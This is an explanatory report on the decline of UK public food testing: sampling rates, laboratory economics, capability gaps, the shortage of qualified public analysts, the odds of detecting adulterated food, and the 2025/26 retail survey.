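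Even below target, Germany sampled far more than the UK. It took 362,000 samples in 2019, or about 4.4 per 1,000 people, while the UK took just under 50,000 in 2019/20, or about 0.75 per 1,000. The comparison is rough because even the German states count samples differently. When the food chemists surveyed their regional associations in late 2021, they found that only two states had a legal definition of a sample, and that there was disagreement over whether to count samples taken for special programmes.

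The survey also found a drawback to fixing the number of samples. Authorities with limited resources were trading the number of samples against the effort of collecting them and how thoroughly laboratories tested each one. Under the formula, if the councils in the worked example had to keep taking 6,000 samples after the 20 per cent cut, the laboratory would have £20 to spend on each instead of £50. The states could report meeting the target while testing each sample for fewer things, and authorities' funding often depends on how fully they meet it.

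The rule did not protect laboratories from budget cuts either. The chemists reported that many states had reduced staff by merging laboratories or cutting budgets, while population growth had raised the required number of samples by about 10 per cent since 1970. They still want a target because they consider it necessary for checking compliance with consumer protection law. They propose raising the total from 5.5 to 6 per 1,000 people and counting some checks that usually do not count now, such as examining a company's recipes or website.

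### The argument against a target

In 2022 the Food Standards Agency argued against setting a target number of samples. It said nobody could work out an ideal number, and cited a review that had found widely different sampling practices abroad. It also argued that a target would not account for efficiency, since a few samples aimed at a known risk may uncover more than many routine ones, and some official tests may repeat what food companies have already done. Finally, a council could fill its quota with more of the tests it already buys, and the country's laboratories would still lack the capacity for specialised ones. Miles had used the phrase "hitting the target and missing the point" to describe the general worry to the Public Accounts Committee in 2019.

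EY's *Phase 2* (2019), a review the consulting firm did for the agency, was also cautious about copying Germany. EY found that Germany had well-funded laboratories and high rates of sampling and detection, but did not accept that this made its system better, because Germany ranked third in the EU's rapid alert system for food and the UK ranked second. These rankings are weak evidence because the system shares warnings about food that authorities have already found unsafe, so a country's rank reveals little about what they have missed.

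In 2019 the National Audit Office recommended that the agency work out how much sampling it needed to be confident that businesses were managing food risks. Three years later the agency replied, in effect, that it could not. Its reasoning is stronger against setting an ideal number than against setting a minimum. Germany's figure of five samples per 1,000 people dates from 1934 and was not calculated for the conditions of 2019, but professional associations could still use it to measure the shortfall. Britain has no such figure, so a council can halve its sampling without missing a target.

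Having no minimum for sampling also has side effects, because councils do have targets for inspections. The food leads in the 2020 interviews said that these targets drew money and officers away from sampling. A council short of money will tend to favour the duty that has a target. A minimum for sampling would remove that bias, but a council might then meet it with the cheapest tests available, as the German experience suggests. To prevent this, the rule would have to specify some of the tests as well as the total.

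Northern Ireland already has something close to a quota. In the 2020 interviews, food leads there said regional groups and laboratories told councils how many hygiene and standards samples to submit each month. Northern Ireland's councils took about 4.5 samples per 1,000 people in 2019/20, slightly above the German rate for 2019. Their sampling is also funded differently, so the monthly numbers may not be the reason the sampling rate stayed high.

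## Which tests disappear first when laboratories compete on price

Laboratories that compete on price tend to drop the tests customers rarely order, because each test requires a serviced instrument, an accredited method and practised chemists, whether five samples arrive in a year or 500. By 2022 the public analysts' laboratories in England and Wales could still do the tests councils bought most, such as those for allergens and meat species. They had little or no ability to test for genetically modified food, packaging chemicals and several other things, so some samples went to specialist laboratories or abroad.

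### Why a rare test costs more

Before a laboratory can offer a new test for enforcement, its chemists must develop the method, prove that it works on their own equipment and obtain accreditation. MacDonald and Bradley (2019), in *Review of Official Laboratories in Feed and Food Enforcement*, judged the cost of this work prohibitive unless someone guaranteed the laboratory large numbers of samples and a budget to pay for them.

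The arithmetic for a whole laboratory also works for a single test. As an illustration, suppose it costs £20,000 a year to keep one method ready and another £50 to test each sample. If n samples arrive in a year, each one costs the laboratory

50 + 20,000 / n

Each test costs the laboratory £90 if it handles 500 samples a year, but £1,050 if it handles only 20. Few councils would pay that when a meat species test costs £150 to £200. At a price of £175, the laboratory needs 160 samples a year to break even.

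A laboratory without competitors could keep rare tests going by charging more for common ones. If five rarely used methods cost it £100,000 a year and it ran 2,000 common tests a year, it would have to add £50 to the price of each common test. A rival that dropped the five methods could bid £50 less per test and would probably win the contract. The Food Standards Agency described a similar outcome in 2022, saying that many of the analyses food law requires were commercially unviable and that laboratories that could not afford to accredit and run them had stopped offering them.

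### What councils buy

The councils that answered the agency's survey in February 2022 mostly bought tests for allergens, at £100 to £150, and for meat or fish species. Both were among the cheapest tests they reported. Price may not be the only reason, because an undeclared allergen can kill and the horsemeat scandal had shown the need to check species.

Councils also ordered fewer of some tests than their officers thought they needed. The most common request was for more species testing, particularly DNA analysis of unusual meats and novel foods. Many also wanted more testing of cereals, herbs and spices for contaminants such as mycotoxins, which are poisons produced by mould.

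More than 80 per cent of the responses mentioned problems that delayed results, usually couriers disrupted by Covid-19 or the need to send samples abroad, though councils with complaints may have been more likely to reply. Slow results give officers another reason to avoid an unusual test, and each lost order raises the cost of each remaining sample.

### The gaps in 2019 and 2022

As Britain prepared to leave the EU, the Food Standards Agency commissioned a two-part review of official laboratories. MacDonald and Bradley carried out the first part for Fera, a laboratory company that the environment department, Defra, then owned jointly with the outsourcing company Capita. They sent a questionnaire to every official laboratory in the UK, and all of them replied. The laboratories could cover the microbiology, but in chemistry they had little or no capability in seven areas:

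- the full range of regulated plant toxins
- legally required tests on packaging and other materials that touch food
- halogenated persistent organic pollutants, such as dioxins
- glycidyl fatty esters, contaminants that can form when manufacturers refine vegetable oil
- some animal feed additives
- some authenticity tests
- genetically modified food and feed.

Councils could still get all these tests, because official laboratories passed samples on to National Reference Laboratories, other British laboratories or partners overseas. The official laboratories also had the instruments and skilled staff to take on new methods if someone paid for the work. But MacDonald and Bradley warned that the laboratories could not develop and accredit the methods in time for Brexit.

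Three years later the Government Chemist surveyed the five public analysts' laboratories in England and Wales, which reported ten areas of limited or no capability. The table lists these alongside the work the Food Standards Agency had reported by September 2026, some of it funded by grants.

| Gap reported in 2022 | Work reported since |
|---|---|
| Genetically modified food | Grant for DNA testing |
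| General screening for unknown substances | Pilot study on accrediting such methods |
| DNA and other alternatives to the usual antibody test for allergens | Grant for allergen testing |
| Residues of veterinary medicines | Grant |
| Isotope analysis to check the authenticity of meat | Grant for authenticity testing in general |
| Geographical origin | Review of methods |
| Pesticides | Grant |
| Food supplements | No specific project |
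| Rapid screening of herbs and spices for adulteration | Research on alternative methods |
| Food contact materials, such as packaging | Study of one group of packaging chemicals planned |

The lack of general screening may be the most serious problem. Most tests look for a substance the chemist has chosen in advance, so a laboratory that tests spices for one illegal dye can miss another. Without a broader screen, officers have to guess what is wrong with a food before they order a test.

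The 2022 list looks worse than the 2019 one partly because it covers fewer laboratories. MacDonald and Bradley's 2019 review included the specialist laboratories that work for national pesticide and veterinary medicine programmes, and it found that official laboratories across the UK could test for every regulated pesticide. The 2022 survey listed pesticides, but it covered only public analysts' laboratories. These laboratories sent all their veterinary residue samples outside the public analyst system, though not necessarily abroad.

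The national programmes suggest that a specialised test can survive if one buyer plans the work. The Health and Safety Executive organises pesticide monitoring, and the Veterinary Medicines Directorate does the same for animal medicines. EY, which wrote the second part of the review, reported that the farming industry paid for the veterinary programme and shared the cost of the pesticide programme with government. Laboratories that do this work can expect samples every year, whatever councils spend.

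Even with central planning, the choice of foods to test still depends partly on which laboratories are available. Officials gave this explanation in January 2026, when members of an advisory body, the Expert Committee on Pesticide Residues in Food, questioned whether the pesticide programme was sampling too many minor foods, such as figs and spices, compared with strawberries, according to the committee's *Minutes of the meeting of the Expert Committee on Pesticide Residues* (2026). A member added that the figs' country of origin was a possible risk factor.

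Neither list distinguishes tests that laboratories had dropped from those they had never offered, so the lists cannot show the order in which tests disappeared. They do show that the remaining capability was concentrated in the tests councils ordered most, as expected from the cost argument.

### Which gaps have closed

The clearest advance is in DNA testing. Pierce (2026) reported in *Annual science update to the FSA Board* that grants in 2025/26 had helped establish digital PCR as a new official method. This technique counts copies of a chosen stretch of DNA, so in principle it could help measure genetically modified ingredients or detect allergens. Pierce did not specify which foods the laboratories now test with it.

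The Food Standards Agency had announced funding for veterinary residue, pesticide and authenticity tests by September 2023, but did not report that the tests were in routine use, and Pierce's 2026 update left this unclear. Public analysts' laboratories can now send samples to National Reference Laboratories at a subsidised price, so councils can use specialised tests without every laboratory having to set them up. Pierce also announced a review in 2026/27 of whether the present laboratory model is sustainable.

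### Sharing out the rare tests

MacDonald and Bradley thought it wasteful to expect every public analyst's laboratory to provide every test. They proposed that National Reference Laboratories train two or three laboratories in each specialised test, and that those laboratories then receive all the UK's samples for it. A different group could specialise in each field to spread the work. They also suggested authorising more reference laboratories to do official testing. Fera stood to gain from this advice, since it is the National Reference Laboratory for plant toxins, persistent organic pollutants and food contact materials (Fera, *NRL Annual Report Chemicals in Food and Feed 2024-25*).

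Cost is still a reason to support the proposal. If the whole country ordered the rare test in the illustration for 150 samples a year, five laboratories sharing the work equally would each spend £717 a sample. Two laboratories would each spend £317, and a single one would spend £183. But if that single laboratory failed, nobody could do the test.

EY recommended having at least two potential suppliers for every official test, though one could be private or overseas. A central body would direct samples to particular laboratories, so that none had to maintain an expensive test for a handful of samples. EY also proposed funding more testing through a levy on food and feed businesses. It conservatively estimated that a levy of 0.01 per cent of revenue, with an allowance of £100,000 per business, would raise about £9.3 million.

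### Tendering and the private supplier

A laboratory bidding for a council's work can offer a full range of tests without being able to do them all, because it may subcontract. A council comparing bids may therefore see little difference between a laboratory that can test for plant toxins itself and one that would send the sample to another laboratory.

The Food Standards Agency blamed this competition for the closure of many public analysts' laboratories over several decades. EY likewise attributed the falling number of official laboratories to the outsourcing of work from council-owned laboratories. When a laboratory closes after losing a large contract, its other customers have fewer bidders to choose from. This helps explain how a single private supplier, which the agency did not name, came to do most of the testing in England and Wales by 2022.

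There are good arguments for using private laboratories. A company that also tests for manufacturers and supermarkets can spread the cost of a method over many more samples. In the illustration, ten council samples would cost £2,050 each on their own, but £117 each if commercial customers sent another 290. The company can use the same instrument for both kinds of customer and invest in a new one without competing with schools and social care for council money.

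Companies also do much of Britain's specialised testing already. Fera holds five National Reference Laboratory roles, and LGC houses the Government Chemist. But buyers make longer commitments for reference work. For example, the Food Standards Agency offered a four-year contract, starting in April 2025, for the reference laboratory for food and feed additives. How the buyer pays seems to matter more than who owns the laboratory, since a private laboratory can maintain a rare capability if someone pays it to do so, and council-owned laboratories have closed when they ran out of income.

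Private ownership brings its own risks. A company has no reason to keep an unprofitable test for the public good. It may also earn more from food businesses than from the councils that police them, and EY reported that worries about such conflicts of interest had limited the use of private laboratories. A second supplier for each test would give councils an alternative, but both suppliers might have the same conflict. If the company that does most of the country's testing became insolvent, the other four laboratories would have to test more than twice as many samples as before.

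### The closure of the Forensic Science Service

In 2022 the Food Standards Agency considered relaxing the requirements for official laboratories so that more private companies could do the work. It rejected the idea, largely because of what had happened to the Forensic Science Service, the government-owned company that analysed crime-scene evidence for police in England and Wales.

The Home Office announced in 2010 that it would wind down the Forensic Science Service over two years, saying that the service was losing £2 million of public money a month. It had provided 60 per cent of forensic services, and the government assumed that private companies could take over its work. The service closed in 2012.

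The agency's case study describes what followed. One large private provider, Key Forensic Services, went into administration and made more mistakes afterwards. Another, Randox, stopped providing toxicology services after allegations that data had been manipulated. Results took longer and trials were delayed. Police forces took much of the work in-house and came to do about 80 per cent of it, but budget cuts reduced investment there too. Estimated police spending on forensic services fell from £120 million in 2008 to about £50 million in 2019, which was 0.4 per cent of the total police budget. The science committees of both Houses of Parliament found significant failings in the transfer of the work to companies and police forces.

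The agency said that unusual forensic tests became difficult, expensive or impossible to obtain after the Forensic Science Service closed. It saw the same pattern in food testing. Police forces and councils both had shrinking budgets and bought tests in a competitive market, where companies offered only profitable tests.

This last claim is the most relevant to food, but the case study gives no example of a forensic test that disappeared. An insolvency and allegations of data manipulation are evidence that private suppliers can fail, which is a different problem. The spending figures may also exclude work that police did themselves, in which case part of the fall reflects the move in-house. The agency was also arguing for its preferred option, targeted funding for existing laboratories, and did not weigh the failures against the £24 million a year that the government had been losing.

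The forensic and food testing markets also differ. The Home Office closed one dominant forensic provider in a single decision, whereas many councils closed small food laboratories one at a time. Police forces could build their own laboratories, but a council that loses its public analyst cannot have trading standards officers certify samples instead. Private food laboratories also have commercial customers, while forensic companies depend heavily on the police, so common food tests are probably at less risk of disappearing than the comparison suggests. Rare food tests may be at greater risk, because a council can avoid the cost of an unusual test by never taking the sample, whereas a serious crime puts pressure on the police to pay for the evidence.

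### Testing abroad

Sending samples abroad can be efficient for rare tests, since a laboratory that serves several countries receives more samples than one serving only Britain. Before Brexit, EU laboratories routinely ran tests that British laboratories didn't offer and provided extra capacity. Afterwards, EU ports held up some samples, and the Food Standards Agency concluded in 2022 that these laboratories had become a less reliable fallback.

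In 2024 a group of 30 trade and professional bodies complained to the environment secretary that Britain lacked the laboratory capacity to test food imports. Grocery Gazette's *Shoppers to foot bill for lack of Brexit border control labs* reported that importers had been advised to have samples tested in Germany, which raised their costs. The group was campaigning against several problems at the border and had an interest in stressing the expense, but its account fits the gaps that the laboratories had reported.

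Brexit also cut British laboratories off from the EU's reference laboratories, which the EU funds to develop test methods, train staff from National Reference Laboratories and advise the European Commission. Britain had shared the cost of new methods with the other member states, but now had to pay for its own.

The agency responded by commissioning more method development from the UK's National Reference Laboratories. By September 2023 it had developed 13 methods and planned another six that financial year. Its priorities included natural plant toxins and PFAS, a large group of industrial chemicals that persist in the environment. Each method adds to councils' enforcement testing only once a laboratory has gained accreditation for it and someone orders the test.

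### What the UK-EU agreement may restore

Some of this support may return under a new UK-EU agreement on food, animal and plant health, the sanitary and phytosanitary (SPS) agreement. The UK government had intended it to start in mid-2027, but the two sides did not announce the terms until 20 November 2026. It will now apply from 1 March 2028 if both complete their procedures, according to the UK Government's *UK-EU SPS agreement*.

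The European Commission's draft *Agreement Between the European Union and the United Kingdom* puts official food controls in the UK under the same rules as in the EU, with limited exceptions. The UK will also gain access to the European Food Safety Authority and to relevant EU systems and databases, according to the British Agriculture Bureau's *EU-UK SPS Deal* (2026). In *Programme Update*, Howell-Jones (2026) told the Food Standards Agency's board that this access would help the agency respond faster to cross-border food incidents.

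Access to the EU reference laboratories is less certain. The UK Government's *SPS Agreement*, a list of the laws in scope, includes Regulation 2017/625, which governs those laboratories. Renewed cooperation is therefore plausible, but adopting the regulation does not by itself readmit British laboratories to the network. In September 2026 Pierce still described realignment with the network as something to consider.

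The agreement will also add to what needs testing. Britain will adopt new or revised EU limits for PFAS, heavy metals, mycotoxins and plant toxins, and an EU ban on bisphenol A in food packaging, according to the UK Government's *Food manufacturing, processing and standards* (2026). The 2019 review identified both plant toxins and packaging as gaps. The new limits could bring laboratories more orders, but only if councils or the agency can pay for them. In June 2026 the agency's board welcomed that year's funding for work on the agreement and asked about funding for later years, according to its minutes (Food Standards Agency, 2026).

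Fewer border formalities may also make it quicker to send food samples to the EU. Councils would then wait less for unusual tests, but British laboratories would have less commercial reason to offer them.

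## The shortage of qualified public analysts

Extra money cannot quickly restore food testing if nobody is qualified to certify the results. Only a chemist with a particular qualification, which typically takes about four years to earn, may sign the certificate that councils rely on in court. Britain had 61 public analysts in 2000, and the whole UK had fewer than 20 in 2026. The surviving laboratories offer few posts to train for, so analysts who retire may not be replaced.

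### Why the signature matters

With more funding, a laboratory could hire more chemists and run its instruments at weekends, but a public analyst would still have to sign every certificate. *The Food Safety (Sampling and Qualifications) (England) Regulations 2013* recognise only one qualification for public analysts, the Mastership in Chemical Analysis (MChemA), which the Royal Society of Chemistry awards. The Food Safety Act lets the Secretary of State approve others, but when the Food Standards Agency consulted on the rules in 2023, respondents could not name an equivalent.

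Councils appoint an individual analyst, not a laboratory. One analyst told the agency that when Staffordshire's laboratory closed in 2018, the council wrote to appoint them without discussing it first. The analyst declined because the laboratory where they worked was also about to close.

Signing requires judgement. Minton, Treharne and Davies, one of the private laboratories, told the agency that for many results the analyst has to weigh several factors, rather than just check a number against a limit, before giving an opinion on whether the food complies with the law.

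### The MChemA

The qualification is more than 100 years old and has had its present name since 1968, according to the Royal Society of Chemistry's *Safeguarding the public*. Applicants need experience in a public analyst's laboratory or a similar one, and the support of their employer. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Mastership in Chemical Analysis (MChemA) Regulations, Syllabus and Guidance Notes 2024* (2024) sets out three stages:

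- Part A is a three-hour paper on the theory of analytical chemistry.
- Part B consists of two four-hour papers on food, drinking water and agriculture, including the law.
- Part C is a one-day practical exam. To enter, candidates must first score at least 80 per cent for a portfolio that covers 12 laboratory techniques, 20 certificates and 20 assessments of product labels.

In the practical exam, assessors play the parts of council officers and laboratory technicians. Moran, Low and colleagues describe an exercise about bacon of supposedly poor quality in *Mastership in Chemical Analysis (MChemA) Assessors’ Report 2022*. The bacon shrank in the pan and left a white residue, which should have suggested added water. The candidate investigated possible contamination instead and never asked for the meat content or salt tests that would have revealed the water. The assessors still gave marks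 for a systematic approach, and the candidate passed the exam. A working analyst who made the same mistake could miss a fraud even in a fully equipped laboratory.

Each part takes place once a year, and candidates must pass one before entering the next. Someone who registered in January and passed everything first time would need more than two and a half years. The usual time is about four years, according to the Royal Society of Chemistry's *Mastership in Chemical Analysis (MChemA)*, and candidates normally have to finish within six. Part B has been a particular obstacle. Kent Scientific Services, a council laboratory, told the Food Standards Agency that only 20 per cent of candidates had passed the old version.

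The exam fees are modest. A candidate who passes each part at the first attempt pays £1,018 plus the society's membership fee, or roughly the price of six meat species tests. Working time probably costs more, and the employer bears that cost if it grants paid study leave. The society encourages candidates' mentors to support requests for this leave but does not oblige employers to grant it.

### How many analysts are left

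No organisation has published a continuous count of public analysts. Duncan Campbell gave The Independent the figures for 2000 and 2013, and The Guardian's *Testing times for trading standards' food analysis as public funds dry up* (2014) gives two more without naming a source. The figures for about 2011 and 2021 come from Jane White's 2021 conference talk, though White may not have been counting analysts throughout.

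| Year | Area covered | Source | Public analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | "Britain" | Campbell, in The Independent | 61 |
| 2007 | Not stated | The Guardian | 41 |
| About 2011 | Not stated | White | 37 |
| Early 2013 | "Britain" | Campbell, in The Independent | 32 |
| Start of 2014 | Not stated | The Guardian | 29 |
| 2021 | England, Scotland and Wales | White | 23 |
| 2023 | Great Britain | Kent Scientific Services, to the Food Standards Agency | 22 |
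| 2026 | UK | Pierce | Fewer than 20 |

The counts come from different people but form a consistent series, which fell by 64 per cent between 2000 and 2023. Pierce's figure covers the whole UK, so the number has fallen by at least three more since 2023.

The profession's own body, the Association of Public Analysts, also decided to close after its membership fell from over 100 at its peak to fewer than 20 by 2023, according to Campbell in *As the Association of Public Analysts winds up*. The association had written training guides and organised courses for MChemA candidates, so its closure leaves that work for others to take on.

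### Why laboratories stopped training successors

According to Minton, Treharne and Davies, a laboratory thirty years ago might have had five or more people who held the MChemA or were close to it, including many of its section leaders. By 2023 it typically had one or two, in the most senior posts. Minton, Treharne and Davies also recalled that vacancies for analysts used to come up every quarter and now came up once a year at most. Kent Scientific Services reported that one laboratory had a single analyst.

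A chemist in such a laboratory could spend four years qualifying and then wait for a colleague to retire before a post opened. The respondent from Minton, Treharne and Davies had asked potential candidates why they did not pursue the qualification. They said they were put off by the lack of posts, the long decline of the service and the workload of qualified analysts, but not by the effort of qualifying. These were one respondent's conversations, but recruitment figures also suggest that there were few openings. The Food Standards Agency put the average number of newly qualified analysts and food examiners appointed in England at zero a year between June 2018 and June 2023. Its *Professions regulated by the FSA* records that councils had nominated two people as public analysts since January 2020. Both figures can be correct if the two people were appointed outside England or had qualified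 earlier, or if the agency rounded a small average down to zero.

Training also becomes harder to arrange as the number of analysts falls. Every candidate needs two mentors, one of whom must hold the MChemA and work in a different laboratory. The Royal Society of Chemistry recommends that they meet at least every three months. A profession of about 20 people therefore has to supply mentors as well as sign certificates, appear in court and often manage laboratories.

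The loss of specialised tests adds to the problem, because candidates need experience across a wide range of work. If their own laboratory does not do a particular kind of analysis, they may have to ask another laboratory for results to interpret. Dropping rare tests to save money therefore also makes it harder to train analysts who could later reintroduce them.

### When an analyst retires

If analysts worked for an average of 20 years after qualifying, a profession of 20 would need one new analyst a year to replace those who retire. In 2022, one candidate took Part C and passed, while two sat Part A and two sat Part B. That would be about enough to keep the profession at its present size, but not to rebuild it. Between 2013 and 2023, the number of analysts fell from 32 to 22, a net loss of about one a year.

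A laboratory that loses its only analyst can recruit from another, but that leaves the other laboratory with a vacancy. It could also borrow an analyst, since some already hold appointments in more than one UK nation and at least one signs certificates electronically from any location. But borrowing doesn't replace an experienced colleague who can recognise an adulterated spice under a microscope or advise an officer which test to order. Campbell warned in 2013 that the laboratories' expertise would be lost in the long term.

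There may still be enough analysts for routine work. Councils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland took about 10,400 chemical samples in 2019, which is about 650 for each of the 16 analysts White counted in England and Wales in 2021, or roughly three per working day. Minton, Treharne and Davies thought that enough people were qualifying to meet current needs, but that the service would struggle in an emergency. Minton, Treharne and Davies also said that each sample now takes more effort, because samples arrive in smaller batches but still need a wide range of tests. If councils had the money to return to the 2013/14 sampling rate, each analyst would have about 1,800 samples a year, and the shortage of analysts could then limit testing.

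Better pay elsewhere might also draw chemists away, but the responses to the agency's consultation contain no figures comparing analysts' pay with industry's. The candidates who spoke to Minton, Treharne and Davies did not give pay as a reason. Pierce reported in 2026 that officials were comparing government scientists' pay with the private sector's, but that review may not cover public analysts because they work mainly for councils and companies.

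### Support for training

The Food Standards Agency spent £72,000 in 2025/26 on training existing analysts and MChemA students. Eight students sat exams in 2025, compared with five across the three parts of the MChemA in 2022. Exam fees for the eight would come to at most £4,160, so most of the money probably went on courses or other support. The Government Chemist also supports trainees.

Pierce expected the eight students to increase the number of analysts significantly. If all of them qualified and nobody left, the profession would grow by at least 40 per cent. But Pierce did not specify which parts they had taken, and a student who sat Part A in April 2025 could not finish before September 2027. The students would also need posts, which training grants can't create unless laboratories have enough work to pay for another senior chemist.

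The Royal Society of Chemistry has changed Part B as well. Since October 2022 candidates have been able to look up legislation during the exam, and they answer four questions in four hours instead of five questions in three hours. The first two candidates to take the new version told the assessors that it was closer to an analyst's real work. Kent Scientific Services hoped that more people would pass, but said in 2023 that it was too early to tell whether they would.

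### Whether to accept other qualifications

In its 2025 review of the rules, the Food Standards Agency recommended recognising qualifications equivalent to the MChemA when it next makes substantive changes to the regulations. The review is inconsistent about who would decide which qualifications are equivalent. Its main text names the Royal Society of Chemistry and the agency itself, and refers to countries with which the UK has free trade agreements. Its list of actions names UK NARIC, a national body that compares qualifications, in consultation with the society. The change would not add any analysts at first, because the agency knows of no equivalent qualification.

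Some respondents wanted to go further by letting people qualify for part of the job, such as chemical analysis, labelling or microscopy, so laboratory staff could take on more responsibility in stages. The National Reference Laboratory that responded pointed out that EU countries rely on a mix of education and relevant experience, and the agency knew of no other country with a requirement like the UK's. Official food testing can evidently work without an MChemA, at least in other legal systems.

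Public analysts objected that a single sample can require more than one specialism. A chemist qualified only in species testing might be able to certify a butcher's mince, but a packaged burger could also need checks on its fat content, additives and label wording. Someone who can run a test does not necessarily know how to judge the result against the law. Minton, Treharne and Davies also argued that two or three specialists would spend more hours in total than one analyst, because they would have to consult each other.

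The laboratory argued mainly that an easier exam would not create vacancies. The agency accepted this and did not lower the standard. Public analysts have an interest in protecting a qualification they hold, but their argument fits the evidence that few posts were available. It is less convincing for an emergency, when a laboratory might have plenty of work and too few people to sign certificates. Partial qualifications could help then, if the courts trusted them.

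### Food examiners

Food examiners, who certify microbiological results, qualify under looser rules than public analysts, so they offer a rough test of what such rules can achieve. Under *The Food Safety (Sampling and Qualifications) (England) Regulations 2013, Schedule 2*, the accepted qualifications include an honours degree in microbiology, some master's degrees and the MChemA. An examiner also needs at least three years' experience of examining food in a suitable laboratory. A microbiologist with the right degree can therefore qualify through work, without further exams.

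The number of food examiners in the UK fell by 29 per cent between 2013 and 2023, from 55 to 39, close to the 31 per cent fall in Britain's public analysts over the same period. Closures do not explain the later part of the decline in examiners, because the number of microbiology laboratories had been stable since 2016. The UK Health Security Agency suggested that laboratories were struggling to keep these highly trained staff, according to Food Safety News.

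The similar percentages suggest that neither stable laboratories nor several routes to qualification are enough to maintain a specialist workforce. Entry rules may still make a difference, since the number of examiners might have fallen further under stricter ones. If public analysts' laboratories had the same trouble keeping staff, a new qualification route would help only as long as the people who used it stayed.

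## What fewer public tests miss, and whether industry testing fills the gap

Public laboratories test a tiny share of the food on sale, so when they test less, rare problems go unnoticed for longer. Food companies now run about five authenticity tests for every chemical sample that councils take. But companies mostly check their own supplies, regulators see only some of the results, and many small shops probably aren't covered. Nobody appears to have measured whether the loss of public laboratories has harmed consumers.

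### The chance of finding a bad item

Suppose a share p of the packs of a food are bad, for example because someone has mixed in cheaper meat. An officer who picks one pack at random has a chance of 1 − p of getting a good one. If the officer picks n packs independently, the chance that all of them are good is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one bad pack is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 per cent of packs are bad, testing 300 leaves a 5 per cent chance of missing the problem. A 64 per cent cut, like the one in councils' chemical sampling between 2013/14 and 2019, would reduce the sample to 108 packs and raise that chance to 34 per cent.

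| Share of packs that are bad | Chance of finding one with 300 samples | Chance with 108 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 66% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 10% | 2,995 |

The cut barely changes the chance of finding a fault in one pack in ten, and a fault in one pack in a thousand would probably go undetected even with 300 samples. Officers get another chance each year to find a problem that lasts. At 108 samples a year, the chance of finding the 1 per cent problem reaches 96 per cent after three years, so the cut mainly delays its discovery by about two years. A fraud involving a single consignment may be over by then.

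The formula assumes that every sample gets a test that can reveal the fault. If a council has 300 packs of mince tested only for fat, n is zero for detecting horsemeat. Councils took roughly 10,400 chemical samples in 2019 across many foods and tests, so n was probably far below 300 for most combinations of food and test.

### Aiming samples at suspected foods

Officers can make up for a cut by sampling where bad packs are more likely. With 108 samples, they regain the 95 per cent chance of finding at least one if about 2.8 per cent of the packs they choose from are bad, instead of 1 per cent. If 5 per cent are bad, the chance is 99.6 per cent, higher than 300 random samples would have given.

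Market figures can point to foods that are likely to be faked. *Elliott Review into the Integrity and Assurance of Food Supply Networks* (Elliott, 2013), the interim report of the government's inquiry after the horsemeat scandal, gave the example of manuka honey. New Zealand, where almost all manuka honey comes from, produced about 1,700 tons a year, but an estimated 1,800 tons went on sale in the UK alone. An officer who knew these figures could expect to find fake manuka honey with a few tests.

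Targeted sampling fails when the problem is in foods that officers don't suspect. If they use 86 of their 108 samples on suspected foods, they have 22 left for everything else, and only a 20 per cent chance of detecting a problem that affects 1 per cent of those other foods. If they use all 108 on suspected foods, they have no chance of detecting it.

According to the National Audit Office's *Food safety and authenticity in the processed meat supply chain* (2013), English councils took over a quarter fewer samples in 2011/12 than in 2009/10, partly because of smaller budgets and partly through better targeting. The auditors accepted that concentrating on known risks had made testing more efficient, but thought the loss of locally chosen samples had left fewer chances to spot new risks.

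Elliott recommended that regulators and companies run random tests alongside targeted ones, across a wide range of foods known to be vulnerable to fraud. Such a programme could catch an unexpected fraud in olive oil, but it would miss one in a food not known to be vulnerable.

### The 2025/26 retail survey

The Food Standards Agency's yearly retail survey, which also gives the public analysts' laboratories work, uses targeted sampling. For the 2025/26 survey, the laboratories bought 845 products from 20 food groups, most of which the agency chose using intelligence and market trends. They bought covertly from shops, caterers and websites, taking about 40 per cent of samples from large businesses and 60 per cent from small ones. To limit the burden on enforcement bodies, they took no more than two samples from the same business in any one council area.

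Forty-five of the products were oats and oat foods, which the laboratories tested for research into mould toxins. Public analysts assessed the other 800 against the law, international standards and industry guidance. The table shows the Food Standards Agency's overall results and its results for selected foods.

| Samples | Assessed | Satisfactory | Share satisfactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 800 | 572 | 72% |
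| From large businesses | 313 | 258 | 82% |
| From small businesses | 487 | 314 | 64% |
| Dubai-style chocolate | 45 | 1 | 2% |
| Ashwagandha (herbal) supplements | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| Goat meat | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| Lamb burgers | 40 | 21 | 53% |
| Ground cumin | 40 | 40 | 100% |

Some of the failures were dangerous. Of the 45 pistachio-filled "Dubai-style" chocolates, 18 contained undeclared peanut or sesame, and eight exceeded legal limits for mould toxins. Other failures were minor, and 12 of the chocolates failed only because of their labels. Across the whole survey, labelling was the only fault in 96 of the 228 unsatisfactory products. The other 132, about one in six of all products assessed, had some other fault.

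Half of the meat sold as goat was sheep. One frozen pack contained DNA that matched none of the seven species in the standard test, so the laboratory sequenced it and identified deer. A laboratory without access to sequencing could have established that the meat was not goat, but could not have identified the species.

The survey cannot show how much of the nation's food is faulty. The agency picked foods it already suspected and bought similar numbers of each, regardless of how much people eat. Dubai-style chocolate therefore counts for slightly more in the total than fresh chicken, which had 40 samples. If the agency had replaced the 85 samples of chocolate and ashwagandha supplements with more cumin, and all of it had passed, the satisfactory rate would have been 81 per cent instead of 72, with no change in what shops were selling. To estimate a national rate, the agency would have to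 sample all kinds of food at random and weight the results by how much people buy.

The same caution applies to the gap between large and small businesses. West (2026), in *FSA sounds alarm as over a third of samples from small retailers*, correctly reported that 36 per cent of the samples from small retailers failed, but this does not mean that 36 per cent of the food in small shops is faulty. All the goat meat came from small businesses, but leaving it out raises their satisfactory rate only to 66 per cent, so it explains little of the gap. The mix of other foods also differed, and the agency did not publish a comparison that adjusts for this.

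### Would more British testing have caught the horsemeat?

Irish officials discovered the horsemeat scandal. The Food Safety Authority of Ireland had noticed that beef was becoming much more expensive without a matching rise in retail prices, while horsemeat was getting cheaper. In November 2012 it decided to test beef products for adulteration. It found horse DNA in 10 of 27 burger products, according to its *FSAI Horse Meat Incident Survey 2013*. Food Law News' *FSA investigation into horse DNA found in some burgers* (2013) reported that the level was very low in nine of the ten. Horse made up 29 per cent of the meat in the tenth, a Tesco burger, according to the Irish agriculture minister in Dáil Éireann's *Food Labelling* (2013).

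British authorities had not tested for horsemeat since 2003, when they found no significant problem, but they did test for other species. A national database recorded 833 samples tested for type of meat in 2012, and one in six contained a species that should not have been there, up from one in ten in the previous two years. Officials had evidence before the Irish results that meat substitution was common and possibly growing.

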